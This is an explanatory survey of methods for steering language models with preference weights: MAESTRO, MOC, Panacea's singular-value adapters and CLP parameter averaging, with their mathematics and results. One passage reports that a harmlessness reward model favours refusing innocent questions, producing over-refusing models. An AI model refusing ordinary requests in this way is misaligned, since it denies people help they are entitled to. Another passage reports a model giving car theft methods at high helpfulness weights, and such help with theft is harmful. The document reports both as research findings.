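The prompt "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" comes from MAESTRO, a method Lee and colleagues published in October 2026. A fixed passage follows that sentence, instructing the model to prioritize objectives with higher weights and describing each objective in one line, such as "avoid harmful, unsafe, or unethical content" for harmlessness. The user's question comes last.

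The training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning. The model has an extra output layer for each objective that predicts how well a response will score. The advantage $\hat{A}_i$ is roughly the amount by which the actual score on objective $i$ exceeds the prediction. The program combines the advantages using the weights in the prompt:

$$\hat{A} = w_1\hat{A}_1 + \dots + w_m\hat{A}_m.$$

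For each token of the response, PPO then minimizes

$$-\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,\hat{A}\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model generated the response. A positive advantage makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Clipping removes the incentive to push a probability further once it has moved 20% in the right direction, so that one batch can't change the model too much.

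Suppose a response scores 1 point better than predicted on harmlessness and 0.5 points worse on helpfulness. If the prompt says "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", the combined advantage is $0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$, and training makes the response more likely. With the percentages swapped, the advantage is $0.2 - 0.4 = -0.2$, and training makes the response less likely. Unlike in MO-ODPO, the size of these differences matters. If the response had scored only 0.1 points worse than predicted on helpfulness, the combined advantage would have been positive for both prompts.

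Sharing one model between all the preference weights makes the drift penalty stronger relative to the reward. Some of what the model learns is the same at every weight. If the training weights favour neither objective, that shared part is trained with an average weight of 0.5 on harmlessness. A rewarded soup trains a separate model with a weight of 1 on harmlessness, so with the same $\beta$, the relative penalty is twice as strong in the shared model. Lee and colleagues got better fronts by halving $\beta$ for two objectives and dividing it by three for three objectives. They also raised the limit on total drift in those runs, which may account for part of the gain.

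### Making the rewards match the weights

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, start from the same PPO training but add a second goal. In their method, MOC (multi-objective control), the model's average rewards should also be close to the weights themselves. The input begins with a marker for each objective followed by its weight, without any description. The objective is

$$\max_\theta\; c_1\,\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{J} \;-\; c_2\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}(\bar r_i - w_i)^2 - 0.1\Big), \qquad c_1 + c_2 = 1.$$

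Here $\mathbf{J}$ contains the PPO objectives for the separate rewards, and $\bar r_i$ is the average reward on objective $i$ after rescaling. The second term is a penalty that applies when the mean squared difference between rewards and weights exceeds 0.1.

The toy problem shows how this could help. A model that always gives C, with rewards (0.75, 0.75), loses little weighted reward by ignoring the weights. But at an extreme such as (1, 0), where C is the wrong answer, the mean squared difference between its rewards and the weights is 0.31. That is 0.21 over the limit, so the extra term penalizes C, while A matches the weights exactly. At weights of (0.5, 0.5), C's difference is 0.06 and there is no penalty.

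The penalty can also push a reward down. With two objectives and an active penalty, the effective weight on objective $i$ is $c_1 w_i + c_2(w_i - \bar r_i)$. If the user's weights are (0.8, 0.2), the average rewards are (0.6, 0.9), and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both 0.5, then the effective weights are 0.5 and −0.25, so this step trains the model to do worse on the second objective. He et al. accept this and stress that a higher reward isn't always a better outcome when the aim is control.

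He and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simulated fisherman who spends each of 200 time steps either fishing or gathering wood, with a 50% chance of success either way. The fisherman ends up with about 100 items however he divides his time. With weights of 0.6 for wood and 0.4 for fish, gathering only wood gives a weighted reward of 60, while a 60/40 split gives 52. PPO trained on the weighted reward alone tended towards one resource. He and colleagues count this as a failure to follow the weights, although collecting only the higher-weighted resource maximizes the weighted reward. MOC's agent collected wood and fish roughly in proportion to the weights, so a weight in MOC is closer to a share of the result than to an exchange rate.

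In each training step, the program draws prompts and pairs them with weights from a fixed list of 11 vectors, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. The model responds, and the reward models score the responses. The program then chooses $c_1$ and $c_2$ for each response to make the combined gradient of the two terms as short as possible. Earlier work on multi-objective optimization proved that this combination improves both terms unless the combined gradient is zero. Computing the separate gradients of a model with 7 billion parameters would take several backward passes, so He and colleagues choose the coefficients from the advantages instead. The step ends with a PPO update that uses these coefficients.

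On HH-RLHF with Llama-2-7B, MOC had a hypervolume of 14.2 for humour and helpfulness, compared with 6.1 to 6.8 for RiC, rewarded soups and the direct approach. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it had 10.2, compared with 8.9 to 9.3 for the others. The direct approach covered only five weight vectors, which limits its hypervolume. He et al. measured control with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the results come in the same order as the weights and around 0 if the order is random. MOC scored 1.00 on both pairs of objectives, rewarded soups scored 1.00 and 0.96, and RiC scored 0.78 and 0.91, so MOC and rewarded soups barely differed on this measure. With all three objectives, MOC's average fell to 0.66 and RiC's to 0.33.

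He and colleagues then removed each term in turn, using Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training objective | Hypervolume | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 10.9 | 0.96 |
| Weighted reward only | 6.3 | 0.56 |
| Matching only | 1.9 | 0.02 |

The rescaling may explain part of the last row. He and colleagues subtract the running average from each reward, divide by twice the standard deviation and add 1. An average response therefore has a rescaled reward of 1, and a weight of 0.5 corresponds to a response one standard deviation below average. On its own, the matching term never sets a target above the average reward.

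The middle row suggests that the weighted reward alone gives weak control. But MAESTRO steers well without a matching term, so the term can't be necessary in every setup. Lee and colleagues did not use MOC as a baseline.

### Choosing the weights to train on

MOC's list covers the weights evenly. MO-ODPO and MAESTRO draw them from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one concentration parameter for each objective. With two objectives, the probability density of a first weight $w$ is proportional to

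$$w^{\alpha_1-1}(1-w)^{\alpha_2-1}.$$

If both concentrations are 1, all weights are equally likely. Values below 1 make weights near the extremes more likely, and values above 1 make weights near the middle more likely.

| Concentration | Draws with one weight below 0.1 | Draws with both weights between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 41% | 13% |
| (1, 1) | 20% | 20% |
| (5, 5) | 0.2% | 47% |

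Gupta and colleagues tried five concentrations from 0.3 to 1.5 and found that 1.0 worked best for the conversations and 0.7 for the summaries. On the conversations, low concentrations produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On the summaries, high concentrations made all the responses cluster around one point of the front. *Conditioned Language Policy* had already reported in 2024 that a prompt-conditioned model was sensitive to the choice of concentration.

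Lee and colleagues use a small proof to show how training on a fixed distribution of weights can neglect some of them. Suppose 10% of the training weights are hard to serve. One model earns a weighted reward of 1.0 on the easy weights and 0.5 on the hard ones, while another earns 1.2 and 0.3. Training to maximize the average reward favors the second model, which averages 1.11 against 0.95, even though it does worse on the hard weights, where performance was already poor. When the gain on the easy weights equals the loss on the hard ones, as here, this happens whenever the hard weights make up less than half of the training weights.

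The argument assumes that improving a model at some preference weights makes it worse at others. Lee and colleagues show that a model that could give the best possible answer at every weight would be optimal under any sampling distribution. The distribution matters because real models share their parameters between all weights and train for a limited time.

### Moving the samples towards the worst-served weights

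MAESTRO changes the concentrations during training. Its objective is a contest between the model's parameters $\theta$ and the concentrations $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\boldsymbol{\alpha}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim\text{Dir}(\boldsymbol{\alpha})}\big[J_{\mathbf{w}}(\theta)\big],$$

where $J_{\mathbf{w}}(\theta)$ is the model's average weighted reward when the prompt contains $\mathbf{w}$. The model tries to raise the reward, while the sampling distribution moves to the weights at which the reward is lowest. Lee and colleagues could have trained on the single worst weight vector each time, but it can jump abruptly from one place to another as the model improves. A Dirichlet distribution with limited concentration keeps the samples spread over a neighbourhood.

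Each iteration first updates the concentrations and then the model. The program draws eight weight vectors, and the model answers one prompt with each. The program gives each response a score $R_j$ and computes, for every objective,

$$g_i = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}(R_j - \bar R)\big(\log w_{j,i} - \mathbb{E}[\log w_i]\big), \qquad \alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta g_i}.$$

$\bar R$ is the average score in the batch, $\mathbb{E}[\log w_i]$ is the average of $\log w_i$ under the current distribution, and $\eta$ is the step size, which is 0.1 for two objectives. If low scores tend to come with high values of $w_i$, $g_i$ is negative and $\alpha_i$ grows. The update is multiplicative, so the concentrations stay positive, and the program also keeps them between 0.001 and 100. It then draws 64 new weight vectors from the updated distribution and runs the PPO step on them.

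A batch of two is enough to show the arithmetic. Training starts with concentrations of (1, 1), for which $\mathbb{E}[\log w_i]$ is −1. Suppose the weights (0.9, 0.1) get a score of 0.3 and the weights (0.2, 0.8) get 0.7, so the average is 0.5. Then

$$g_1 = \tfrac12\big[(-0.2)(0.895) + (0.2)(-0.609)\big] = -0.150,$$

$$g_2 = \tfrac12\big[(-0.2)(-1.303) + (0.2)(0.777)\big] = 0.208.$$

The new concentrations are $e^{0.0150} = 1.015$ and $e^{-0.0208} = 0.979$. The average weight on the first objective, on which the model did badly, rises from 50% to 50.9%. After fifty updates with the same gradient, it would be 86%. If the model instead did worst at balanced weights, both concentrations would grow and more of the sampled weights would be close to balanced.

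To compute the scores $R_j$, the program compares each response with the others in the batch, turns the result into a number between 0 and 1 for each objective, and weights those numbers. With raw weighted rewards, a reward with large numbers would dominate the update. Lee and colleagues call this method a heuristic, since the update no longer follows the exact gradient of the objective above. Rescaling each reward by its known range worked about as well. Only the sampling uses these scores. The model still trains on the raw weighted reward, so a reward with large numbers can still dominate its training.

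A low reward at some weights doesn't prove that the model has more to learn there. In the toy problem, a perfect model earns 1 at the extremes and 0.75 in the middle, so the distribution would keep moving to the middle even though nothing is left to improve. On BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful prompts, Lee and colleagues found much higher weighted rewards at the extremes than near the centre, and reported that the distribution concentrated on the interior. They take this as a sign that the distribution is concentrating where the objectives really conflict. Measuring the shortfall from the best achievable reward would be more precise, but finding that reward would require the separate training runs that a conditioned model is supposed to replace.

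### MAESTRO against fixed distributions

Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO's adaptive sampling with three fixed sampling distributions by training the same model on HH-RLHF with each. For harmlessness and helpfulness, a concentration of (5, 5) was the best of the fixed distributions, and MAESTRO covered the same span with a modestly better trade-off at every point. For humour and helpfulness, (5, 5) was the worst, and its front collapsed. Sampling near the extremes with (0.5, 0.5) recovered much of the front, but none of the fixed distributions covered the hard regions, and MAESTRO's advantage was much larger than for harmlessness and helpfulness.

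This agrees with what Gupta and colleagues found using a different loss and model, so the best fixed concentration does seem to depend on the objectives. The ablation is weaker evidence that no fixed distribution could match MAESTRO, because it tested only three, all symmetric. A developer could search for a better one, but each candidate would require another training run, and the search would have to be repeated for each new pair of objectives.

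Adaptive sampling helps little when objectives barely conflict. Lee and colleagues replaced the summary-quality reward with one that ranked responses almost independently of faithfulness. MAESTRO then produced nearly identical summaries at every weight. Even separate models for each weight vector gave only slightly different results, so the lack of variation came mostly from the objectives.

HH-RLHF's harmlessness reward model also gives high scores to refusals of innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. Every method trained on it therefore produces models that refuse such questions when the harmlessness weight is high, and following the weights more closely makes this worse. The problem doesn't arise on BeaverTails, where refusing is usually right.

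### Removing the description of the objectives

Lee and colleagues used BeaverTails to test how much the fixed passage in MAESTRO's prompt contributes. They trained a version without the passage, keeping only the sentence with the percentages. It still responded to the weights, but its fronts extended less far at the extremes. This reduction was greater for humour and helpfulness than for harmlessness and helpfulness.

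They attribute this difference to a stronger conflict between humour and helpfulness. Their measurements suggest the conflict is weaker, since the reward models for humour and helpfulness rank 35.6% of response pairs the same way, compared with 26.1% for harmlessness and helpfulness. A more likely reason is that "humorous" is a poor label for what the humour reward measures. Brief, casual replies earn a higher humour reward, and the description includes instructions to "keep it brief and casual" and to ask quick clarifying questions. A model given only "Be 80% humorous" has to learn this from the rewards.

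## How does Panacea turn the weights into singular values?

Panacea (Zhong et al., 2024) puts the preference weights inside a low-rank adapter instead of in the prompt. Each objective has its own small part of the adapter, and the objective's weight sets the strength of that part. The design relies on singular value decomposition, a way of splitting a matrix into simple pieces.

### Splitting a matrix into directions

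A matrix turns an input vector into an output vector. Singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a product of three others:

$$M = U\Sigma V^\top.$$

The columns of $V$ are input directions and the columns of $U$ are output directions. Within each set, the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. $\Sigma$ is zero except on its diagonal, which holds non-negative numbers $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ called singular values. Multiplying out the product gives a sum with one term per singular value:

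$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each term multiplies the input's length along $v_i$ by $\sigma_i$ and outputs a vector of the resulting length in direction $u_i$. A matrix's rank is the number of its non-zero singular values, so a low-rank adapter has only a few of these terms.

A small example has singular values of 3 and 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = 3\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + 1\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

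This matrix triples inputs that point along (1, 1) and leaves inputs along (1, −1) unchanged. If the second singular value rises from 1 to 2, the rows become (2.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 2.5). All four entries change, but the matrix still triples inputs along (1, 1) and differs only in doubling inputs along (1, −1). Changing one singular value can therefore alter the whole matrix while affecting only how much it scales inputs along one direction.

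### An adapter with its own singular values

LoRA gives its addition to each frozen matrix $W_0$ the same rank. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AdaLoRA*, wanted to spend more of the rank on the matrices that matter most. They gave the adapter the form of a singular value decomposition, so that a program could remove an unimportant term by setting its singular value to zero:

$$W = W_0 + U\Sigma V^\top.$$

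Computing exact decompositions of many large matrices throughout training would be very expensive. Zhang and colleagues instead trained $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ directly and added a penalty to the loss:

$$\|U^\top U - I\|^2 + \|V^\top V - I\|^2.$$

The penalty is zero when the columns have length 1 and are at right angles. Training only pushes it towards zero, and a trained entry of $\Sigma$ can become negative, so the entries are only approximately singular values. $\Sigma$ starts at zero and the other two matrices start with random entries, so the adapter initially has no effect.

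Zhong and colleagues call this form SVD-LoRA. They say they use the same kind of penalty, but they don't include it in the training objectives they write out. Among later adapters, SoRA drops the requirement that directions be at right angles, while PoLAR and SteLLA keep it but let $\Sigma$ be any small matrix, according to the review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026). Panacea needs $\Sigma$ to be diagonal, so that each pair of directions has exactly one number.

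### Appending the preference weights

Panacea puts the preference weights in the singular values of an SVD-LoRA because there are only eight of these per matrix at rank 8. The simplest way to make parameters depend on the preference weights would be to have a second network generate all the parameters. Zhong and colleagues considered this infeasible for a whole language model and difficult even for an adapter, since a rank-8 LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model still has nearly 20 million parameters.

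For each matrix, Panacea learns $k$ ordinary singular values and appends the $m$ preference weights, multiplied by a learned scale $s$:

$$\Sigma = \text{diag}(\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_k,\; s\,w_1, \dots, s\,w_m).$$

Written as a sum, the adapted matrix is

$$W(\mathbf{w}) = W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top + \sum_{i=1}^{m} s\,w_i\,u_{k+i}v_{k+i}^\top.$$

The first sum is the same for every user and can hold whatever helps all the objectives, such as a better general style of answering. The second sum has one term per objective, scaled in proportion to that objective's weight. Each objective therefore contributes a rank-one term to each matrix, whereas LambdaMix gives each objective its own adapter.

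Take a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, $k=8$, two objectives, and a learned scale of 0.01. With weights of (0.7, 0.3), the program appends 0.007 and 0.003 to the eight learned singular values. $U$ and $V$ have ten columns each, so the trained numbers are

$$\underbrace{2 \times 4{,}096 \times 10}_{U \text{ and } V} + \underbrace{8}_{\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_8} + \underbrace{1}_{s} = 81{,}929,$$

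about 0.5% of the 16.8 million in $W_0$. The preference weights aren't among them, because the user supplies those.

If the user moves to (0.3, 0.7), the appended values become 0.003 and 0.007, and none of the 81,929 trained numbers changes. The adapted matrix changes by

$$-0.004\,u_9v_9^\top + 0.004\,u_{10}v_{10}^\top.$$

This can alter all 16.8 million entries of the matrix, but only through two pairs of directions. The same swap happens in every adapted matrix, with a separate scale and directions for each. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers with seven such matrices each, so the user adjusts 224 matrices with two numbers. The published code also multiplies each adapter by a constant of 64, which the formulas here leave out.

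With two objectives, each matrix changes linearly as the first weight goes from 0 to 1. At (0.5, 0.5) it is exactly the average of the matrices at (1, 0) and (0, 1), as it would be in a rewarded soup of those two. Unlike a soup, Panacea also trains at intermediate settings, so it can learn directions that make the averages work well. The model's behaviour need not change linearly, because an input passes through many changed matrices with nonlinear steps between them.

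### One training iteration

Each iteration has four steps:

1. The program draws a batch of training data.
2. It draws a weight vector and writes it into the reserved entries of $\Sigma$ in every adapted matrix.
3. It computes the objectives for the resulting model and combines them using the same weights.
4. It updates $U$, $V$, the learned singular values and the scales by gradient descent. The preference weights receive no update.

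The scales and learned singular values all start at zero, so the preference weights initially have no effect on the model. The gradient for a direction is proportional to the number that multiplies it, so the first update from the combined objective can change only the scales and singular values. The directions begin to change once those numbers are no longer zero.

Zhong and colleagues drew extreme vectors, such as (1, 0), more often than the others. At (1, 0), the second objective's term has a weight of zero, so only the first objective influences how its directions are trained. Sampling too many extreme weights later caused problems for MO-ODPO, but that model had no separate directions for each objective.

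Panacea's design doesn't depend on a particular training method. With reinforcement learning, the objective $J_i$ is the average reward minus the drift penalty, and the program generates responses and scores them as before. With DPO, each objective has its own fixed preference labels, and the weights apply to the losses.

Suppose helpfulness labels favour response $y_1$ and harmlessness labels favour $y_2$. With $d$ standing for $s(y_1) - s(y_2)$, where $s(y)$ is the DPO score from earlier, the combined loss for the pair is

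$$-w_1\log\sigma(d) - w_2\log\sigma(-d).$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = w_1$, so at weights of (0.7, 0.3) the model should assign a 70% probability to $y_1$ being the preferred response. The target in Panacea's DPO version changes gradually with the weights, while the label in MO-ODPO flips at a threshold.

With supervised fine-tuning, each objective has its own set of example answers, and $J_i$ is the average log-probability that the model assigns to them. If the sets cover the same prompts and the weights are equal, the best possible model imitates each set half the time. For humour and helpfulness, it would give a funny answer to half of the requests and a plain, helpful one to the rest. The objective does not require any answer to be both.

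### Two ways to combine the objectives

The usual way to combine objectives is the weighted sum, $\sum_i w_i J_i$. Zhong and colleagues also tried the Tchebycheff function, which looks only at the objective that is doing worst:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_i\ w_i\,(J_i - z_i).$$

Here $z_i$ is an ideal value that no model can exceed on objective $i$, so the difference $J_i - z_i$ is zero or negative. The program minimizes the largest weighted shortfall.

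In the toy problem with answers A (1, 0), B (0, 1) and the weaker C (0.45, 0.45), no weighted sum selects C, but the Tchebycheff function can. With ideal values of 1 and equal weights, A has weighted shortfalls of 0 and 0.5, B has 0.5 and 0, and C has 0.275 on both objectives. C's largest shortfall is the smallest of the three, so the Tchebycheff function selects it. It selects C whenever the first weight is between 0.355 and 0.645.

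In their reinforcement learning version, Zhong and colleagues apply the function to each response separately. A model that gives A half the time and B the other half then has an average shortfall of 0.5, even though its average rewards, (0.5, 0.5), are better than C's. This version suits a user who wants every answer to be balanced.

The Tchebycheff function also requires the highest possible reward on each objective, which is hard to find for a reward model, so Zhong and colleagues considered it less suitable for reinforcement learning than for DPO. The DPO and fine-tuning objectives are averages of log-probabilities and can't exceed 0, so the ideal value is 0. In the DPO experiments, however, the Tchebycheff version had a slightly lower hypervolume than the weighted sum, at 0.317 against 0.322 on Llama 1 and 0.334 against 0.337 on Llama 2. Zhong and colleagues also prove that both functions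 recover the whole Pareto front if the adapter can represent the best model for every weight vector.

### Results on helpfulness and harmlessness in 2024

Zhong and colleagues ran their main experiments on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2 on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. They didn't use released chat models because safety training had made those models hard to steer towards helping with dangerous requests. Panacea had eight shared singular values in every experiment.

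Panacea's hypervolume was 77% higher than that of rewarded soups, the main baseline, with reinforcement learning on Llama 1 and eleven weight vectors from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The table gives the hypervolumes, all with the weighted sum as the training objective. The reinforcement learning numbers are large partly because Zhong and colleagues multiplied the rewards by five. The rows use different units, so they can't be compared with one another.

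| Objectives | Model and training | Soups' hypervolume | Panacea's hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | Llama 1, reinforcement learning | 517.28 | 915.04 |
| Helpful, harmless | Llama 2, reinforcement learning | 519.38 | 840.45 |
| Helpful, harmless | Llama 1, DPO | 0.319 | 0.322 |
| Helpful, harmless | Llama 2, DPO | 0.318 | 0.337 |
| Helpful, harmless, concise | Llama 2, reinforcement learning | 13,519 | 17,097 |
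| Helpful, harmless, concise | Llama 2, DPO | 0.171 | 0.177 |

Panacea's large advantage appears only with reinforcement learning. The DPO rows come from a different test, which measures how often the model ranks two recorded responses in the same order as the labels. They therefore provide little evidence about the answers the model would write itself.

On Llama 2, the average weighted reward was 14.68 for Panacea and 8.59 for the soups, so Panacea's answers also suited the requested weights better. The soups' results were more evenly spaced on that model, but this is partly because points on a narrow front lie closer together. Zhong and colleagues repeated the Llama 2 experiment with three random seeds, and Panacea did better each time, but they ran the other experiments only once.

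In the three-objective experiment, the reward for conciseness was 4 points for a response of up to 50 tokens, minus one point for each further 50 tokens. Panacea's results spread evenly over the front, while most of the soups' results clustered in one corner.

Zhong and colleagues averaged the soups' $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ separately and then multiplied the averages, which may have weakened this baseline. At equal weights, this gives each model's own adapter, such as $U_1\Sigma_1V_1^\top$, a factor of one eighth instead of one half. The remaining six eighths consist of mixed products such as $U_1\Sigma_2V_1^\top$. The total still roughly equals the average of the adapters if the two models have nearly the same $U$ and $V$, but the mixed products may be useless if these matrices diverged in training. Averaging the finished adapters would have avoided this problem.

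The sample responses show that behaviour can change unevenly with the weights. When asked about the ways a car can be stolen, the Panacea model refuses if all the weight is on harmlessness. The largest change comes by a helpfulness weight of 0.25, where the model answers in general terms. At higher weights it gives more specific methods, and from 0.75 it also gives advice on preventing theft.

### Against eleven separate models

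In the Llama 1 experiments with reinforcement learning, Zhong and colleagues also trained a separate model for each of the eleven weight vectors. Panacea's single model had a better and smoother Pareto front. They suggest that what it learned about one trade-off helped with the others, a benefit that separate models can't get.

Greater capacity probably doesn't explain Panacea's advantage over the separate models. At any fixed weight vector, Panacea's adapter has rank at most ten, and the separate models' adapters had rank nine. An ordinary adapter of rank ten could represent anything that Panacea can at that setting, so the advantage probably comes from how training went. This was a single run, and separate models with more training or better settings might have caught up. RiC also beat the direct approach, so that approach, as researchers run it in practice, isn't a reliable upper limit.

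No experiment in the paper or its appendices compares Panacea with a model given the preference weights in its prompt. Zhong and colleagues cite RiC, DPA and SteerLM as work from the same period but use only soups and separate models as baselines. Their results support training one model on many preference-weight vectors over training separate models and averaging them. They don't show that putting the preference weights in the singular values works better than putting them in the prompt. Later papers tested that comparison directly.

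### Up to ten objectives

To test more objectives, Zhong and colleagues switched to supervised fine-tuning, an easier way to train. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to generate answers to Alpaca's instructions in ten styles: humorous, philosophical, sycophantic, helpful, concise, creative, formal, expert, pleasant and uplifting. They then trained Panacea on these answers, starting from the same Llama model, and measured how well it predicted test answers in each style.

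| Styles | Weight vectors tested | Soups' hypervolume | Panacea's hypervolume | Ratio per style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 56 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 715 | 0.01 | 0.12 | about 1.3 |

Zhong and colleagues emphasize that Panacea was ten times better with ten styles, but hypervolume multiplies lengths along every axis, so small advantages compound. An advantage of 28% on each of ten axes makes the volume twelve times as large. The last column removes this effect by taking the third root of the ratio for three styles, the fourth root for four, and so on. By this measure, Panacea's advantage grew between three and five styles but not clearly after that.

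The ten-style test also covered a limited set of mixtures. The weights moved in steps of 0.25, so no test vector could give weight to more than four styles. The experiment therefore didn't test the case of a user who wants a little of all ten.

The responses blend styles, although a model that switched between them would also satisfy the training objective. When asked to add the numbers from 1 to 10 with equal weights on humour and helpfulness, the model writes about putting on a "math superhero cape" and gives the correct answer, 55. Zhong and colleagues found similar behaviour with three to five styles in Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model.

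### Ablations of the scale and the layers

When Zhong and colleagues replaced the learned scale with fixed values from 1 down to 0.00001, every value gave a much worse Pareto front on helpfulness and harmlessness. The shared singular values typically ranged from 0.01 to 0.00001 and differed between matrices. With a fixed scale of 1, preference weights of (0.7, 0.3) would add singular values at least 30 times as large as typical shared ones. The added values would be smaller than nearly all the shared ones at a scale of 0.00001, so the weights would have little effect.

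A learned scale starts at zero, so training begins from the original model, whereas a fixed scale of 1 immediately adds large random changes to every adapted matrix. The ablation doesn't separate the effect of this starting point from the benefit of having a different scale for each matrix.

The choice of which layers to adapt mattered less. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Adapting only the attention parts, only the feed-forward parts or only the first ten layers worked about as well as the other options, but adapting only the last ten layers worked worse. Zhong and colleagues adapted all layers to give the model more capacity. The result suggests that the preference weights need to affect the computation before the final third of the network, perhaps because the kind of answer is largely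 determined by then.

Zhong and colleagues also tracked how the front changed during training. The model quickly became more harmless, then more helpful, and only later covered the whole range between the two. They proposed choosing the training weights based on how fast the model learns each objective, which is similar to the adaptive sampling that MAESTRO introduced in 2026.

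## How do mixed parameter sets and hypernetworks turn weights into parameters?

Panacea gives each objective one pair of directions in every adapted matrix. In *Conditioned Language Policy* (July 2024), Wang and colleagues at Google instead gave each objective its own copy of the parameters. Their method, CLP, averages the copies according to the preference weights before the model generates text. Other methods mix low-rank adapters instead of full copies, or use a second network to compute parameters from the preference weights.

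### Averaging copies of the parameters

A developer using CLP first chooses a set $S$ of parameters that should depend on the weights. The program keeps one copy of these for each objective and a single copy of everything else. For weights $\mathbf{w}$ it computes

$$\theta_S(\mathbf{w}) = w_1\theta_S^{(1)} + \dots + w_m\theta_S^{(m)}$$

and combines the result with the shared parameters to make an ordinary language model. It repeats this step only when the weights change.

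Wang and colleagues tried three choices of $S$ on T5, a family of Google language models:

- The full version copies every parameter.
- The attention version copies only the attention layers. In the 770-million-parameter model, they copied just the first 12 of 24 attention layers, about 20% of all parameters.
- The final-layer version copies only the matrix that produces the logits, which are the model's raw scores for each possible next token. The weights then can't affect any earlier computation.

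The attention version was nearly as steerable as the full one, while the final-layer version was much less so.

All the copies start identical. Training uses the weighted reward as before. The program averages the copies using a new weight vector for each batch of 32 prompts. Each copy's gradient is the averaged model's gradient $g$ multiplied by that copy's weight. With weights of (0.8, 0.2) and plain gradient steps, both copies move in the same direction, but the first moves four times as far. With weights of (1, 0), the second copy doesn't move.

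The two copies drift apart because each step of size $\eta$ changes their difference by $\eta\,(w_1-w_2)\,g$. When $w_1$ is high, the step adds to this difference whatever raises the first reward, and when $w_2$ is high, it subtracts whatever raises the second. The copies therefore specialize without either being labeled as the helpfulness copy. Changes that help equally at all weights cancel out of the difference over many steps and end up in both copies.

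A step at one weight vector also changes the model at others. If the step uses weights $\mathbf{w}$, the averaged model at weights $\mathbf{v}$ moves by $\eta\,(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{v})\,g$. A step at (0.8, 0.2) therefore moves the model at those weights by $0.68\,\eta g$, the model at (0.5, 0.5) by $0.5\,\eta g$ and the model at (0.2, 0.8) by $0.32\,\eta g$.

CLP can also let the user set the strength of the drift penalty, by mixing in some of the starting model. Wang and colleagues write the penalty's share of the objective as a number $a$ between 0.01 and 1, and give the starting model a share of

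$$c = \frac{a - 0.01}{0.99\,a}$$

in the average. At $a=1$ the result is the starting model, and at $a=0.01$ it contains none of it. The halfway point comes early, at about $a=0.02$. This formula is exact for averaging the logits of ideally trained models, and Wang and colleagues borrowed it for averaging parameters.

One of their examples is a news article about a radio presenter, Dave Cash, whose first name doesn't appear in the text. The objectives were factual consistency and overlap with a human-written summary. With most of the weight on overlap, the full version produces the name "Kenny Cash", probably because the article also mentions Kenny Everett. With most of the weight on factual consistency, it uses "a radio DJ" instead, avoiding the mistake. The final-layer version produces the same sentence, with the wrong name, at all three weights shown.

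### What joint training changes

Full CLP averages parameters with the same formula as rewarded soups, but it trains the averages instead of the separate models. Wang and colleagues illustrate why this matters with the three answers from the earlier toy problem: A with rewards (1, 0), B with (0, 1) and C with (0.75, 0.75).

Suppose a model consists of three logits, one each for answers A, B and C. Training on the first objective alone might give (10, 0, 0), which produces A more than 99.9% of the time. Training on the second alone might give (0, 10, 0). Their average is (5, 5, 0), which produces C only 0.3% of the time, although C is the best answer at equal weights.

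If the two sets of logits are instead (8, −8, 4) and (−8, 8, 4), their average at equal weights is (0, 0, 4), which produces C 96% of the time. At other weights, the most likely answer changes at exactly 0.25 and 0.75, as it should. However, (8, −8, 4) gets a first reward of 0.996, slightly less than the 1.000 for (10, 0, 0), so training on the first objective alone would not favor it. Joint training can favor it because it also evaluates the averages, which get a low reward if they never produce C.

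Wang and colleagues tested this problem and found that CLP learned the best behaviour but rewarded soups did not. But their theory doesn't imply that separate training always fails. With a drift penalty, the ideal logits for any weights are the weighted average of the ideal logits for the separate objectives. The pair (8, −8, 4) and (−8, 8, 4) is the ideal solution when $\beta$ is 1/16 and the starting model gives all three answers equal probability.

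Perfectly trained separate models could therefore be enough. In practice training is imperfect, and small errors in the separate models can become large errors in the mixture. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting loss when logits are averaged, but the bound is useless when one model gives almost no probability to responses that the other favours, which is likely when objectives conflict strongly.

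### One adapter per objective

In earlier work, Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret kept a full copy of a network for each task. They found that the copies were similar, so they expected low-rank differences to be enough, and in *Pareto Low-Rank Adapters* (2024) they replaced the copies with adapters. Their method, PaLoRA, adds one adapter per task to each matrix and mixes the adapters by the preference weights, which also multiply the tasks' losses. They tested it on image and robotics data, such as labelling street photographs while estimating distances, but not on language models.

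The adapters specialized. On images of two overlapping digits, Dimitriadis and colleagues set the weights to (−1, 1), which subtracts the first adapter instead of adding it. The network became much worse at recognizing the first digit, while its performance on the second declined less.

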